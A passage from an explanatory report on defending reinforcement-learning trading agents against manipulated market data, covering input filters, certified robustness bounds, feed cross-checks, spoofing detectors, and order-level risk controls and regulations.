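| Attacked data with noise added | 6.57 | 0.25 | 7.85 | 0.39 |
| Attacked data through the autoencoder | 6.94 | 0.24 | 7.83 | 0.39 |
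| Attacked data through PCA | 7.15 | 0.26 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| Average of the three | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

Averaging the three filters' outputs recovered about half of the lost reward on the highway and 95 percent of it when merging. Mohan and colleagues suggest that each filter makes up for the others' failures, but it is unclear why averaging works so well. The noise filter lets the whole attack through, so if each of the other two removed 60 percent of it, the average would still contain 60 percent, compared with 40 percent for either of those two alone. The gain may come from cancelling distortions the filters introduce, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

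The attacker also calculated its changes for the policy without the filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could include them in the calculation and look for a change that survives the averaging. The tables also don't show how well the filtered agent drives on unaltered data. A trading firm would need that figure because the filters would distort its data every day but help only during an attack.

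### Guaranteed minimum scores

The results so far cover only the attacks that researchers tried. A certified lower bound is a minimum average score that holds against every attack up to a stated size, including one by an attacker who knows the policy and the defence. The certificates computed by Li and colleagues work roughly as follows:

1. Before each decision, the agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to its observation.
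2. An attacker with a total budget of ε can only shift the centre of this noise. The probability of any outcome then changes by at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the normal distribution function.
3. The developer runs the agent many times without an attacker and calculates a lower limit for its average score with 99 percent confidence.
4. The developer subtracts the most that an attack within the budget could remove.

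Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the agent averages 0.80 over 10,000 runs. Allowing for chance lowers this to about 0.78. With noise of 0.5, an attack with a budget of 0.1 can lower the average by at most another 0.08, so the guaranteed average is 0.70.

More noise gives a stronger guarantee but makes the agent worse at its job. These figures use the earlier example of buying on a signal, with a budget of 0.1:

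| Noise the agent adds | Profit lost without an attack | Most an attack can change the probability of any outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 38 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 11% | 8 percentage points |
| 1.0 | 29% | 4 percentage points |

The budget covers the whole episode, so an attacker who spreads it over many observations can shift each one only slightly, but the noise affects every decision.

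Li and colleagues tested their certificates on landing a simulated spacecraft, balancing a pole on a cart, and deciding when to repair a machine, but not on trading. For the spacecraft, they used noise of 0.05 and considered budgets up to 1. By their formula, a budget of 0.2 already allows a change of 95 percentage points, so guarantees at larger budgets can be very weak.

Their certificates also cover a risk-averse score, which is approximately:

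average total reward − (|β|/2) × variance of total reward

Agents trained with some risk aversion usually had higher guaranteed scores, even when the final score ignored risk. In the repair task, a cautious agent repaired the machine earlier, so a misread condition was less likely to change its decision. Too much caution made the guarantee worse, as in the spacecraft task, where it improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 but worsened at −0.8.

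The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation, but it may also cover attacks spread over many steps. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Kumar, Levine and Feizi that, with this kind of noise, such an attack can be reduced to one that uses its whole budget at the start. A bigger problem for trading is that the certificate applies only if the live environment behaves like the test environment. It also requires a known range of scores, which is hard to set for a short position because the possible loss has no limit.

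The guarantee also does not cover changes larger than ε, such as the realistic false images that Sun and colleagues used to defeat existing defences. They argue that those defences had looked strong largely because small numerical changes barely alter what an image shows. If an attacker replaced the current order book with a genuine older one, a certificate for small shifts would remain valid but offer no protection.

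### Checking the data before the agent uses them

Software outside the model can compare feeds, reject old data and block implausible prices. If three independent feeds show 100.00, 100.01 and 102.00, using the middle value, 100.01, excludes the faulty 102.00, and an attacker would have to alter two feeds to control the result. Vendors that all rely on one official feed, like the one that failed in New York in June 2024, don't count as independent.

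Any check that compares price feeds needs a tolerance, because even unmanipulated feeds differ slightly and arrive at different times. An attacker who knows that the firm accepts differences of up to three cents can alter the price by two cents without being caught, about as much as Nehemya and colleagues' attack needed on a 100-dollar share. The check doesn't stop such an attack, but it limits how far the attacker can move the price.

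A rule against stale data might reject anything more than a tenth of a second old. It would catch delays caused by a slow connection, but not those caused by an attacker who also rewrites the timestamps. A plausibility rule would have caught the false price falls in Yan and colleagues' test, but one set too tightly would cut an agent off during a real crash, perhaps while it was trying to sell.

### Real orders that pass every check

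None of these checks can reject a spoofer's order, because the order is in the exchange's book with a correct price and timestamp. Only the trader's intention is deceptive, so a program can at most estimate how likely the order is to be a spoof.

Defences against altered observations may also fail to help an agent when the environment itself has changed. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, found that existing robust methods may be unsuitable when an attacker alters the surroundings of an agent acting in a physical or simulated space. Their method first corrects the agent's worst failures with supervised examples, then continues with adversarial training. It improved robustness in their tests, which did not include a market.

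In *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, Lin and Yang (2025) tried to recognise spoofing from its pattern. They inserted artificial spoofing, spread over several price levels, into one day of 2015 data for Cisco, Tesla and Intel. One network compresses the order book. Another combines the result with hand-made indicators and learns to separate normal samples from manipulated ones. A detector then scores how unusual each sample is.

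The best version caught 95 percent of the manipulated samples, but only 40 percent of its alarms were correct. Without the new training method and the first network, the same model caught 73 percent, and 24 percent of its alarms were correct. If spoofing were ten times rarer in the market than in the test, and the error rates stayed the same, only about 6 percent of the best version's alarms would be correct. Most of the orders ignored by an agent that relied on those alarms would then be legitimate.

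The detector is also better suited to investigators than to a trading agent. It evaluates each moment using data from that moment onward, so the agent may already have traded by the time the alarm comes. The spoofing in the main experiments did not adapt to the detector, but a spoofer who knew how it worked could vary the size and timing of the false orders.

In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet present an estimate of a spoofer's profit that is designed to work as a real-time detector. They found that a detector must account for an order's distance from the best price to describe their data adequately. Their approach doesn't need examples of known spoofing, but it flags orders that a spoofer could profit from, whether or not the trader intended to spoof. An agent that discarded every flagged order would therefore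 ignore nearly a third of the large ones.

### Limiting the damage

Firms can also limit an agent's orders regardless of how it interprets market data. A position limit caps its holdings. A price collar blocks orders too far from a reference price, and a kill switch cancels the agent's outstanding orders and stops it from trading.

Suppose an agent may hold at most 1,000 shares, and a price collar only allows trades within 1 percent of 100. If an attacker tricks the agent into buying at 101 and selling at 99, each round trip of 1,000 shares loses 2,000. Neither the position limit nor the collar restricts the number of round trips. A kill switch set to a daily loss of 5,000 would stop the agent after the third round trip, when it had lost 6,000.

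These controls work only if they use data the attacker cannot alter. A collar that takes its reference price from the false feed will move with the false price. In Yan and colleagues' test, a position limit that read the false record of holdings would not have stopped the procedural agent's short selling, but one that used the broker's records could have.

Regulators require some of these controls. US Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 15c3-5, as adopted in 2010, applies to brokers and dealers with access to an exchange or alternative trading system. Their systems must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits and reject orders that exceed price or size limits or appear to be duplicates.

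The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, as originally published, requires investment firms that use algorithmic trading to set price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and a limit on the number of messages they send to a trading venue. Firms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, and must limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy before a person has to switch it back on. The regulation also requires automated surveillance for manipulation, but this covers trading through the firm's own systems, so it is not designed to warn the firm that an outsider is deceiving its agent.

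Both sets of rules mainly control the orders a firm sends. They can stop an agent that suddenly buys far too much or pays an absurd price, but they would not stop one that makes small, normally priced trades for a bad reason. An attacker who knows the limits can still cause many small losses within them, as the day traders in Oslo did.
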